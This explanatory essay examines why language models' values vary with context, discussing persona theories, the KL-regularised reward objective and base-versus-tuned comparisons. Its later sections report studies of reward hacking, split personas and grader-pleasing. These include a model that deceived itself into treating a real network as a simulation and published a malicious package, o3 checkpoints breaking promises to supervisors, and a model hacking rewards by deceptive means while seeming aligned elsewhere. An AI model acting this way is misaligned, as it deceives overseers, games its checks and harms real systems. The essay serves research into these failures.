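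If this reply is right, the model's values should shift towards what people actually say in each setting, and the shifts should nearly disappear once one character dominates in every setting. Anything that keeps the model closer to the Assistant character should also reduce them.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers computed for each token. The activations varied most along a line from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant close to the professional end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved the models away from that end, and the models sometimes behaved harmfully as a result. Keeping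 the activations within a normal range reduced the harmful behaviour without making the models less capable.

Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models in place on this axis, though, and a request for a Reddit post sounds more like a bounded task than an emotional crisis. Drift along this axis may therefore have little to do with the country rankings. The model could still move in other directions, since the default Assistant was far from the extreme on the other main lines of variation. In Gemma, a Google model, the second of these ran from informal roles, such as a podcaster, to systematic ones. Llama-3.3-70B appears both in this study and in the work on deployment contexts, so researchers could measure where each writing task puts it.

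A second reply is that there is no inconsistency to explain. On this view, the Assistant is one stable character who adapts to the job, as a speechwriter does. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona in a way that allows for this. By that definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the person and the situation together predict the behaviour.

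The formula doesn't distinguish this reply from the first. In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same equation, with the form that one persona takes in the current task in place of the type of author. Their example is a responsible professional who asks for details when a request is vague and answers directly when it is clear. A fixed description of this professional in the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so they trained the model to recognise which behaviour each task needed. Someone who saw only the changing behaviour could attribute it to two different people or to one sensible person.

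The two replies differ on values. The definition by Minder and colleagues lets style vary but requires values to stay the same. A stable Assistant might argue for Brazil in a Reddit post and for the United States in an essay, but it should give the same answer in both conversations when asked afterwards for its own judgment. It should also stop adjusting when there is nothing to write. In the run by Trhlik and colleagues without a writing task, Llama's choices still varied with the opening line. That is some evidence against the speechwriter comparison, though the model may have treated the line as an instruction to choose on a Reddit user's behalf.

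The third reply is that people are inconsistent too. The same person may be bolder on a forum than in an essay, and may weigh things differently while writing each. In the formula, P(answer | type, prompt) then changes with the prompt even when the type is certain. Even perfect selection would preserve the inconsistency of the person selected. If this fully explains a model's shifts, they should be about as large as those of individual people who write in both settings, and in the same direction. *Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* contrasts models with humans on this point, describing models' values as highly context-dependent. If that is right, human inconsistency explains only part of the effect.

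The Assistant may be less consistent than any one person because it is assembled from many. Lu and colleagues describe it as an amalgamation of character types, and Minder and colleagues as fragments of many speakers. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out in its reasoning that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model had learned both that the Assistant says no to simple yes-or-no sums and that it is knowledgeable, and acted on both. A model that combines authors in this way should contradict itself even within a single conversation, whereas one that picked a different author for each prompt would stay consistent within it.

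## How could short reward episodes make or keep a model inconsistent?

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually has two aims: the answers should score well, and the model should not drift far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which is the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

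J(π) = average over prompts x of { average of r(x, y) − β × KL[π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)] }

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) is that answer's score, and the inner average is over the model's answers. The reference model π_ref is usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over answers of π(y | x) ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. The same objective applies to human ratings and to automatic checks such as unit tests, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that only the source of r differs.

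J is an average over prompts, which is a weighted sum with one term per prompt. Each term depends only on the answers to its own prompt, so nothing in J compares a forum post with an essay. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this separation to prove that the policy (the full set of answer probabilities) that is best for each prompt taken alone is also the best overall.

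Human comparison data have the same limitation, because a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the raters' predicted choices nor the best policy. So the ratings don't determine how an answer on a forum compares with an answer in an essay.

The best policy for a single prompt has a simple form. Move a tiny amount of probability from answer y′ to answer y. The objective changes in proportion to

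[r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))] − [r(y′) − β ln(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))]

At the optimum no such move helps, so the bracketed quantity must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

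*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as an update on evidence, with the reference model as the starting belief. In the formula, a score on one prompt is evidence about that prompt alone. Marks and colleagues also describe post-training as evidence, but about the Assistant's character, so it applies wherever the Assistant appears.

### From one prompt to two

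Now let A and B be two answers to the same prompt. Dividing their probabilities makes Z(x) cancel, and taking logarithms gives

ln[π*(A | x)/π*(B | x)] = ln[π_ref(A | x)/π_ref(B | x)] + [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]/β

Call r(x, A) − r(x, B) the reward advantage of A in context x. Writing the equation once for a forum prompt and once for a news prompt, then subtracting, gives the log-odds gap:

gap after training = gap in the reference model + (advantage on the forum − advantage in the news)/β

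The imitation example supplies starting values, a 75% chance of choosing A after the forum prompt and 35% after the news prompt. With advantages in units of β, the results are:

| Advantage of A: forum, news | Chance of A: forum | Chance of A: news | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (before training) | 75% | 35% | 1.72 |
| +2, +2 | 96% | 80% | 1.72 |
| +6, +6 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 1.72 |
| +2, −2 | 96% | 7% | 5.72 |
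| 0, +1.72 | 75% | 75% | 0 |

An equal advantage of 2 multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4 in both contexts. Because training has treated the two contexts identically, the log-odds gap between them hasn't moved. The difference in percentages still falls from 40 points to 16, which could be mistaken for progress towards consistency. The same advantage can also make the percentages diverge, for example by raising 20% and 2% to 65% and 13%.

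At an advantage of 6, the model chooses A almost every time in both places, so a user would not notice the remaining gap. A strong reward that is the same everywhere can therefore make a model consistent in practice on the questions it covers.

The gap disappears in the last row only because the reward favours A in the news context and is neutral on the forum. To make the two log-odds equal, the reward has to differ between contexts in the direction opposite to the original bias.

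How much reward these shifts take depends on β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low setting. If scores run from 0 to 1, an advantage of 2β is then only 0.002. A grader that scored A 0.002 higher than B on forums, and B 0.002 higher than A in the news, would be enough to raise the chance of A from 75% to 96% on forums and lower it from 35% to 7% in the news.

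If A and B score the same, however, training leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β doesn't change this. They are studying why trained models give such uniform answers, and they note that ties are common when an automatic check supplies the reward. For example, the reward from a test of whether a program runs doesn't depend on whether the model prefers Brazil, so by the formula, even a great deal of training on programming and mathematics would leave the gap between the forum and the news at 1.72.

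### What the derivation leaves out

The formula describes the optimum, and training may not reach it. Training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so an answer it would give once in a billion attempts may never be rewarded. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also predicts, qualitatively, that when the model can't represent the ideal policy and β is small, training tends to concentrate the model on fewer and fewer acceptable outputs. If this is right, the model could settle by accident on Brazil in forum posts and the United States in essays, even though both answers earned full reward in both places.

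The derivation's more serious omission is that real prompts share the model's parameters, so training on one prompt can change how the model responds to others. The derivation assumes that training can adjust the responses to each prompt separately.

Treating A and B as single answers is another simplification, because thousands of different texts could argue for Brazil. Suppose the grader for forum posts ignores which country a post favors but strongly rewards liveliness, and that before training 10% of the pro-Brazil posts were lively, compared with 5% of the pro-American ones. Training on liveliness would nearly double the odds of Brazil on forums. If the grader for news articles rewards careful sourcing, and sourcing is equally good on both sides, the odds in news articles would stay the same. The log-odds gap between forums and news articles would then grow by up to 0.69, even though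 neither grader rewarded a view about Brazil. A developer who checked the scoring instructions for political or cultural bias would find none.

### Three claims about short episodes

"Short episodes make models inconsistent" could mean that scoring short episodes separately creates the inconsistency, that it fails to remove an inconsistency that was already there, or that the reward favours different values in different kinds of prompt. The formula has different implications for each of these claims.

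This calculation doesn't support the idea that short episodes create inconsistency. If the model starts with a 50% chance of choosing A in both contexts, and A has the same advantage of 2β in both, the chance rises to 88% in both. Separate scoring allows the contexts to differ, but something else has to cause the difference, such as the accidental narrowing described above or a difference in the reward.

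The formula does support the claim that short episodes fail to remove inconsistency, because the objective has no penalty for disagreement between prompts and an even-handed reward does not change the log-odds gap.

Making the episode longer doesn't automatically add the penalty, though. If the forum question and the news question appear in one conversation, and its score is the sum of the two separate scores, agreement still earns nothing extra. A bonus of 2β for matching answers changes that. If the model originally answered the questions independently, at 75% and 35%, the answers matched 42.5% of the time. At the new optimum they match 85% of the time, and the log-odds gap falls from 1.72 to 0.45. The bonus causes this change, and the longer episode only makes the bonus possible. Even then, training on a conversation that contains both questions need not affect the answer to a news question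 that arrives alone.

The formula most directly supports the remaining claim, that rewards that vary with context create inconsistency. The table shows this in the row where the gap goes from 1.72 to 5.72. The derivation doesn't depend on the length of the answer y, which could be one word or a long report.

The short-episode explanation therefore follows from the standard objective only in its weaker form, in which brief scoring preserves an inconsistency that began elsewhere.

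### Split personas

Jan Betley's essay *RL creates split personas* (2026) proposes how training could make a model behave well in some situations and badly in others. He starts from the view that post-training strengthens an Assistant persona, and adds that later reinforcement learning makes the persona conditional. Suppose one training environment rewards cheating, perhaps because its tests are easy to game. The model receives a general update, roughly "hacking is OK", and a conditional one, "hacking is OK in scenarios like this". Other environments, where cheating isn't rewarded, weaken or cancel the general update but affect the conditional one less, so part of it remains.

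In a toy model, let g be the baseline log-odds of cheating in every setting, and let c be an extra amount added only in coding. Each round of training on the faulty coding environment raises both g and c by 1, and each round of training elsewhere lowers g by 1. After four rounds of each, g is back at its starting value and c has risen by 4, so the odds of cheating have grown about 55-fold in coding and are unchanged elsewhere. The step sizes are arbitrary, but the pattern matches the one in Betley's work.

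Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, hypothesise the same division into general and conditional parts to explain their experiments with supervised fine-tuning. So training other than reinforcement learning could also produce this division, if it pushes a model towards different behaviour in recognisably different contexts.

For Betley, a persona includes beliefs as well as values. His main example comes from Anthropic's report on incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security tests. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that if it were on the real internet, publishing a malicious software package would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its secure connections, though they were genuine.

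Betley suggests that reward could teach this in environments where hacking earns reward more easily than honest work and hacking something real is never penalised. In such environments, a model never increases its reward by concluding "this looks real, so I should stop". It might still answer sensibly when a user asks whether such an environment looks real, but conclude that it is a simulation when it has a task to finish there. Anthropic reported that its most recent model did stop when it realised that the environment was real. Betley speculates that this model had received less reinforcement learning, and predicts that more of it, in environments that reward hacking, would teach the model not to stop.

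Betley argues that reinforcement learning exerts no pressure for consistency except where consistency is useful, which puts into words what the missing term in the objective means. He concludes that perhaps no amount of alignment training will make a model reliably good while other environments reward bad behaviour. This holds exactly in the formula, because scores on well-behaved conversations never enter the equation for the faulty coding task. It is less certain in a real model, and Betley accepts that more alignment training probably makes the bad conditional behaviour harder to learn.

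The essay supports the explanation based on context-varying reward better than the one based on short episodes. Its mechanism begins when one environment rewards something the others don't, which could happen in a coding task lasting hours as easily as in one lasting a minute. Most of Betley's examples come from long, complex tasks. He reports no new experiments and describes the view as "far from being proven", though he is fairly confident that the framing makes sense.

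### Or one persona that pleases its grader

A rival explanation is that the model has only one persona, which may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and then do it. Its guess about the grader differs between a forum post and an essay, so the values it expresses differ too, while its underlying aim stays the same.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for such an aim. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise a test. In one copy's documents, the grader favours one way of writing a Python loop and users favour another, while the other copy's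 documents reverse these preferences. If the two copies' code for the same task then differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

The conflict between grader and user is essential because, in early trials with documents about a single authority, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing as that authority. Following the grader therefore looked the same as serving the user.

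The team applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's pull on the model grew during the run relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the difference in their pull stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

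A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The prompt was always the same. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to about 4.2 at the late one.

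This is good evidence that grader-pleasing exists and that reward training can increase it, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways that the team didn't detect. Neither experiment shows that a guess about graders explains why a model prefers Brazil in one kind of text and the United States in another.

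Split personas and grader-pleasing look the same in the formula, because a model that always guesses the reward correctly and acts on the guess will give the same answers as one with a separate habit for each context. Their answers should differ when the model's belief about the grader changes but the prompt doesn't. A model with habits tied to the prompt's wording should answer as before, whereas a grader-pleaser should change its answers, as the late o3 checkpoint did.

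Betley doesn't claim to know which view is better. He thinks split personas explain hidden triggers more naturally. For example, if training teaches a model to reply with a single token whenever the prompt contains the word "banana", he doubts the model pictures a grader who likes such replies. But he concedes that split personas don't really explain why models talk more about graders as training proceeds. He speculates, with about 30% confidence, that this talk is motivated reasoning. A model that began with good values can hardly write "I will now do something bad", but it can write that the grader would want it.

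One researcher who worked on the o3 measurements answered that reasoning about graders seems to raise the reward by the end of training. Training could then reinforce this reasoning just because it earns more, and the reasoning doesn't always accompany bad behaviour.

The two views may also describe different parts of one model. Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model might follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training environments. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes something similar in a passage quoted in the replies to *RL creates split personas*. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of reward hacks, meaning ways of earning a high score without doing the intended task. The model sought reward even by harmful or deceptive means, but it appeared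 aligned wherever grading wasn't prominent. This could be called a single persona that pleases graders when it notices them, or two personas, with the presence of a grader determining which one appears.

### Can shared parameters supply the consistency?

The strongest reason to distrust the formula is that real models generalise from one prompt to another, which might make them consistent even though the objective does not require consistency.

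*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, provides direct evidence of such spreading. They trained two models on identical data for 95% of the computation. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with standard data, while the other was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution in conversations about health. The second model did better on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating in code. If prompts never interfered, as the formula assumes, the health conversations would not have affected the model's behaviour in coding tasks.

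A version that trained the traits across many domains beat its baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, 30 of them by a statistically significant margin, and did significantly worse on three. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

This refutes the assumption of separate prompts, but behaviour can improve on average without becoming more consistent between contexts. Suppose rewarding honesty in health conversations raises the log-odds of an honest answer by 2 everywhere. Both contexts improve, as in the second row of the table, and the gap stays at 1.72. In the toy model, sharing corresponds to g. If a model had only g to adjust, no reward could widen or close the gap between two contexts. Complete sharing would therefore prevent context-varying reward from making a model more inconsistent, but it would also preserve any inconsistency from pretraining.

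A real model has something like both numbers, and the balance between them probably depends on how easily it can tell the contexts apart and whether it gains by doing so. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the same traits in every domain they trained, so the training did little to encourage exceptions. Betley, however, is concerned with environments that reward opposite things. A model can easily tell a prompt that names Reddit from one that asks for a school essay, so it could learn separate habits for the two if the rewards differ.

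Jagadeesh and colleagues also report that a model's good behaviour on one alignment evaluation only weakly predicts good behaviour on another. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between evaluations was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, and one common factor accounted for 28% of the variation. The correlation may be weak partly because the tests are noisy, and a comparison between models doesn't directly measure how consistent any one of them is.

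Developers could also deliberately add what the standard objective lacks, a comparison between a model's answers to different prompts. A commenter on Betley's essay proposed asking a model what it would do in a situation, then training its actual behaviour to match the prediction. Models that misbehave generally predict that they will behave well, so this training would make them behave more as they predict. The commenter couldn't recall anyone having tried quite this, and warned that some of the relevant behaviour, such as deciding that the internet is simulated, appears only in the model's written reasoning, where training against it carries its own risks.

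## What is present before reward training, and how much of it survives?

Asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions can show whether the model's values already shifted with the context before reward training. But post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reward training, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The most direct comparison comes from the value-conflict study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that ten post-trained models rearranged their values to suit the task. In an appendix, they report the same tests on the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and on the post-trained version, called Instruct.

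The dilemmas were based on a psychological theory that arranges ten basic values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Zhang and colleagues took 12 conflicting pairs and wrote three dilemmas for each. In one, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help would mean losing the record, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. GPT-4o expanded each outline into five detailed versions. It also scored the answers from 1 to 6 on how closely the writer resembled someone guided by a given value.

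The neutral prompt asked what the people in the dilemma should do. Other prompts asked the model to answer as a supporter of one of the two values, or put it under pressure by describing an emergency and ruling out compromise. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the ten post-trained models scored highest on a value when answering as its supporter, lower with the neutral prompt, and lowest when answering as its opponent. Under pressure, all ten gave more weight to security and less to hedonism, relative to the other values.

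The Qwen base model showed the same general ordering when it played a supporter or an opponent, so a model can express different values from different perspectives without post-training. But this is the less puzzling kind of variation, because the prompt specifies the perspective. Pretraining trains a base model to continue "assume you are a national strategist" in a strategist's voice.

The pressure prompt doesn't assign a viewpoint, so it comes closer to an unrequested change. The two versions of Qwen responded to it very differently. These are the changes in each value's standing, relative to the other nine, that Zhang and colleagues give in their text:

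| Value | Base model under pressure | Instruct model under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The average size of these five shifts falls from 1.37 points in the base model to 0.54 in the Instruct model, which suggests that post-training reduced an instability that was already there. However, hedonism and stimulation shifted more after post-training than before it, and in the opposite direction, so a reduction doesn't explain all of the changes.

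Under pressure, hedonism fell in all ten post-trained models in the main study, stimulation fell in nine, and conformity rose in eight. Qwen's Instruct version follows this pattern, but its base version shifts the opposite way on all three values. In this one case, the shared direction seems to have come from post-training rather than from the internet text that the different companies' models all learned from.

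Part of the base model's large shift towards power may be an artefact of the prompt's tone. In the pressure prompt, the model is the sole authority with the power to act, and a base model tends to continue in the tone it is given. A grader looking for signs of a power-loving author would find them in a page of curt orders, whichever option the model chose.

Zhang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and leave it out of their main findings. They say the comparison, which covers only one pair of models, is consistent with pretraining creating a capacity that post-training adjusts, but doesn't establish causation.

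### Two older studies that seem to disagree

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that post-training generally made models less consistent. They asked over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, ranging from controversial ones such as euthanasia to harmless ones such as Thanksgiving. A model was consistent if it gave similar answers to paraphrases of a question and to related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal. Llama 3 was about 60% more inconsistent than its base version on related questions, but no less consistent on paraphrases. The other post-trained models were less consistent than their base versions on both.

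Kovač and colleagues found the reverse in a study published the same year. Every tuned model's ranking of values was more stable across conversation topics than its base version's. They measured this by correlating the rankings that followed different conversations. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation was 0.17 in the base model and 0.47 in the chat version.

The two results may be compatible, because the studies treat an undecided model in opposite ways. In their multiple-choice tests, Moore and colleagues measured how much the probabilities the model gave to the options changed from question to question. A model that gave "yes" and "no" 50% each on every question would therefore count as perfectly consistent. Kovač and colleagues recorded the answers themselves. The same model would answer at random, so its ten values would come out in a different order after every conversation,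 and the correlation would be near zero.

If base models are closer to this undecided model than tuned ones are, post-training will appear to reduce consistency on one measure and increase it on the other. A model that has learned to give firm answers can be very consistent or very inconsistent, while an undecided one can be neither. The results from Moore and colleagues fit this reading. On their scale, 0 means no change and about 0.46 means a complete reversal between two certain answers. The base version of Llama 3 stayed between 0.07 and 0.20 on every American topic. The tuned version ranged from 0, on topics where it always gave the same answer, to 0.45. It scored about 0 on women's rights, compared with 0.1 for the base version, and about 0.4 on euthanasia, compared with 0.2.

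People look more like the tuned models. The 84 people who answered related questions averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0 to 0.44, so by this measure they were less consistent than either version of Llama 3. Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, since a person may think euthanasia is moral and still oppose legalising it.

Qwen-72B, which Kovač and colleagues tested only as a base model, reached a correlation of 0.73, well above the chat version of Llama 2. So noise can't explain everything about base models, and the choice of model family can evidently matter as much as post-training does.

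Models can become steadier without reward training. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had only supervised fine-tuning, scored 0.48, and Zephyr, a related model trained with direct preference optimisation, scored 0.62. From all their experiments, including those with assigned characters, Kovač and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation seemed to help if the data were suitable, but they could not draw a clear conclusion about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

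Moore and colleagues mainly changed the question, and Kovač and colleagues changed the conversation before it. Neither study changed the deployment context, for example by asking the same question inside an essay and inside a Reddit post.

### Newer comparisons

In more recent work, whether tuning makes a model more or less consistent seems to depend on the model family. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used several prompts to test how consistent models' political stances were on politicians' social media posts. Agreement rose from 56.9% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 61.7% in the tuned version, but fell from 60.8% to 49.5% in Gemma 3 12B.

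Gemma's agreement fell because post-training made it give neutral answers far more often, up from 3.1% to 22.1%. A model that takes a side after one prompt and stays neutral after another will look inconsistent, even if it never switches sides. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, Gemma's agreement was almost the same before and after post-training (67.8% and 68.2%), while Llama's still rose, from 70.1% to 73.9%. So part of the apparent change in values may be a change in how readily the model states them.

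*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how strongly a sentence in the prompt pulls the answer towards itself. On items from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, tuning made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B more consistent and Gemma 2 9B less so. This is the same split between Llama and Gemma, although the Gemma models are from different generations. It suggests that the effect of post-training depends on how each developer does it, and that there may be no general answer to whether it stabilises values.

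The evidence is clearer for factual questions. In the same paper, added context reduced the performance of three base models by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, and that of their tuned versions by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) similarly found that most base models followed a mistaken belief in the prompt at least as often as tuned ones did. Qwen3-8B was an exception, because its tuned version agreed with the stated belief 18.1% more. Developers have an obvious reason to train a model to stick to the facts when a prompt contradicts them, but questions of taste or politics often have no correct answer.

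*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines whether post-training creates the mechanism for agreeing with a user's opinion or whether the base model already has it. It compares attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The ten early heads with the strongest effect in the tuned model were also active in the base model, but their average effect there was less than half as large (0.051 against 0.116).

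That ratio probably overstates what post-training added, because picking the heads that are strongest in the tuned model favours those that happened to grow. Across the early heads as a group, a line relating the two versions had a slope of 1.33, a smaller increase. The result still suggests that post-training strengthened something that pretraining had built. But it concerns agreement about exam questions, and a model could use quite different mechanisms when it ranks countries in a video blog script.

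### Is a base model really untouched?

All these comparisons use the base model as a record of what human authors wrote. This is nearly right for older models, but recent pretraining data also includes chat transcripts and text written by earlier language models, many of which had been through reward training.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as the last model that did not learn from synthetic text. That is a broad claim, given how rarely companies disclose their data, but even a weaker version would make it harder to attribute a base model's variation to its human authors. Suppose graders at one company reward essays for being balanced and forum posts for being opinionated. Users publish the model's outputs online, and another company pretrains a model on them. The new base model will then vary between essays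 and posts partly because of the first company's rewards. The imitation explanation would still correctly describe how the new model acquired this habit, but that part of the variation would not have come from human disagreement.

Differences between base and tuned models may also partly reflect the layout of the prompt. Tuned models are designed for questions set out as a chat, with markers for the user's and assistant's turns, while base models usually get plain text. The study of attention heads addressed a related difference in phrasing by also running the tuned model with the altered phrasing that the base model needed, but the tuned model kept its chat layout.

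### Training small models on sources that disagree

Researchers can avoid the contamination by training a model from scratch on text they control. Andreas did this with a small network, which learned to tell three kinds of author apart.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses mathematics instead. The researchers trained models with 3.5 million to 3 billion parameters on problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In their main collections, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, and they varied the kind of error in the incorrect solution.

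A pure imitator should give the correct solution half of the probability. Suppose the wrong solution can take five equally common forms. The imitator then gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 10%, so the correct solution is more probable than any single wrong one even though the model has no preference for the truth. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the correct solution with the total for all the wrong ones.

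When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. The exception was one false rule, built differently, that lost out to the truth, and the researchers don't know which property of a rule decides this. A larger model therefore doesn't automatically resolve a disagreement between its sources. If both sides are systematic, it can learn both and keep them in proportion, as the formula for imitation predicts. One would expect a model to treat two political camps, or two sets of preferences among countries, the same way, since their opinions are also systematic.

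For a model's answers to depend on context, the prompt must also indicate which answer to give. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) provided such a clue by training models on documents together with their source web addresses. Putting a web address at the start of a prompt then steered what the model wrote, even if the address was invented. The prompt that mentions Reddit may work in a similar way, although ordinary training text doesn't label its sources as clearly.

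Together, these experiments support each step of the imitation explanation by showing that pretraining can preserve a disagreement, teach a model to recognise its authors, and make a source label switch the model's behaviour. None of them trained a model on writers with different values and then asked it to make the same choice in different genres. They also stop at pretraining, so they don't show how much of the result would survive reward training.

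### What preference training leaves in place

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracks models' values through post-training and finds that most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning, which moves the models' stances towards those in the example answers. Preference training on widely used datasets then changes these stances little or not at all.

This happens because the preferred and rejected answers in the common datasets express much the same values. One may be clearer or more polite, but if both support the same policy, neither stance has a reward advantage in the terms of the earlier derivation, so training on the pair doesn't push the model toward a different stance. When the researchers built artificial pairs with a wide gap in values, preference training did override the values set by supervised fine-tuning, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

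A value that is absent from the base model and appears after post-training can come entirely from the example answers rather than from reward episodes. Comparing only pretraining and reward therefore misses a possible source of values. The weak effect of preference training in these experiments reflects the popular datasets they used. A developer who deliberately rewards particular values should expect a larger effect.

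Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tracked a narrower conflict, between honesty and kindness. In their test, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it between one and five stars, and the model picks what the speaker will say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". To interpret the choices, they used a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to people. It gives each remark a utility:

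U = ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × presentation

Information is how well the listener could work out the true rating from the remark. Kindness is how good a rating the remark suggests, and presentation is how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. The higher a remark's utility, the more likely the speaker is to choose it. The researchers could then estimate the three weights, written ω, from a language model's choices.

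They trained eight versions, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two training algorithms, and measured the weights at regular checkpoints. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. As one would expect, UltraFeedback, which stresses truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information, and an Anthropic dataset that stresses harmlessness raised the weight on kindness.

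But the starting model had a lasting effect. Qwen gave more weight to information and less to presentation than Llama did, whichever data and algorithm the researchers used. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the data changed how each model developed from its starting point but did not make the two models converge.

Their own results include a partial exception. They estimated the balance between information and kindness that a speaker wants to project, where 1 is all information and 0 is all kindness. With proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, all four versions ended near 0.7. With direct preference optimisation, the versions stayed apart, and Qwen came close to 1. So reward training can make different models converge on at least one measure, even in a short run with a single pass through the data.

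It is also unclear which earlier stage of training left the lasting mark. Murthy and colleagues suggest that pretraining data may have an outsized influence, but Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained the starting models. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pretraining data from the effect of the example answers and rewards those developers used.

### Values inside the reward model

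Pretraining can also influence the reward. The grader in reinforcement learning is often a second model, called a reward model. Developers usually make one by retraining an existing language model on human comparisons of responses, so the grader has been through pretraining too.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. A reward model can score any answer, so they asked questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply. In earlier work with this method, one Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favoured "Freedom".

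The new study tested whether this was a pattern, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "friends" and "love"). It used 54 versions of the question, 27 positive (such as the one about the greatest thing) and 27 negative (such as one about the worst thing). On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative versions the difference reversed, as expected if it reflects values and not just a tendency to rank certain words highly. The effect was moderate. Among the ten top-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

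Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of this difference. They found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to these words, in both the tuned and base versions. They also compared each tuned Gemma 2 model with each tuned Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters, 21 pairs in all. In every pair, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" relative to Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size.

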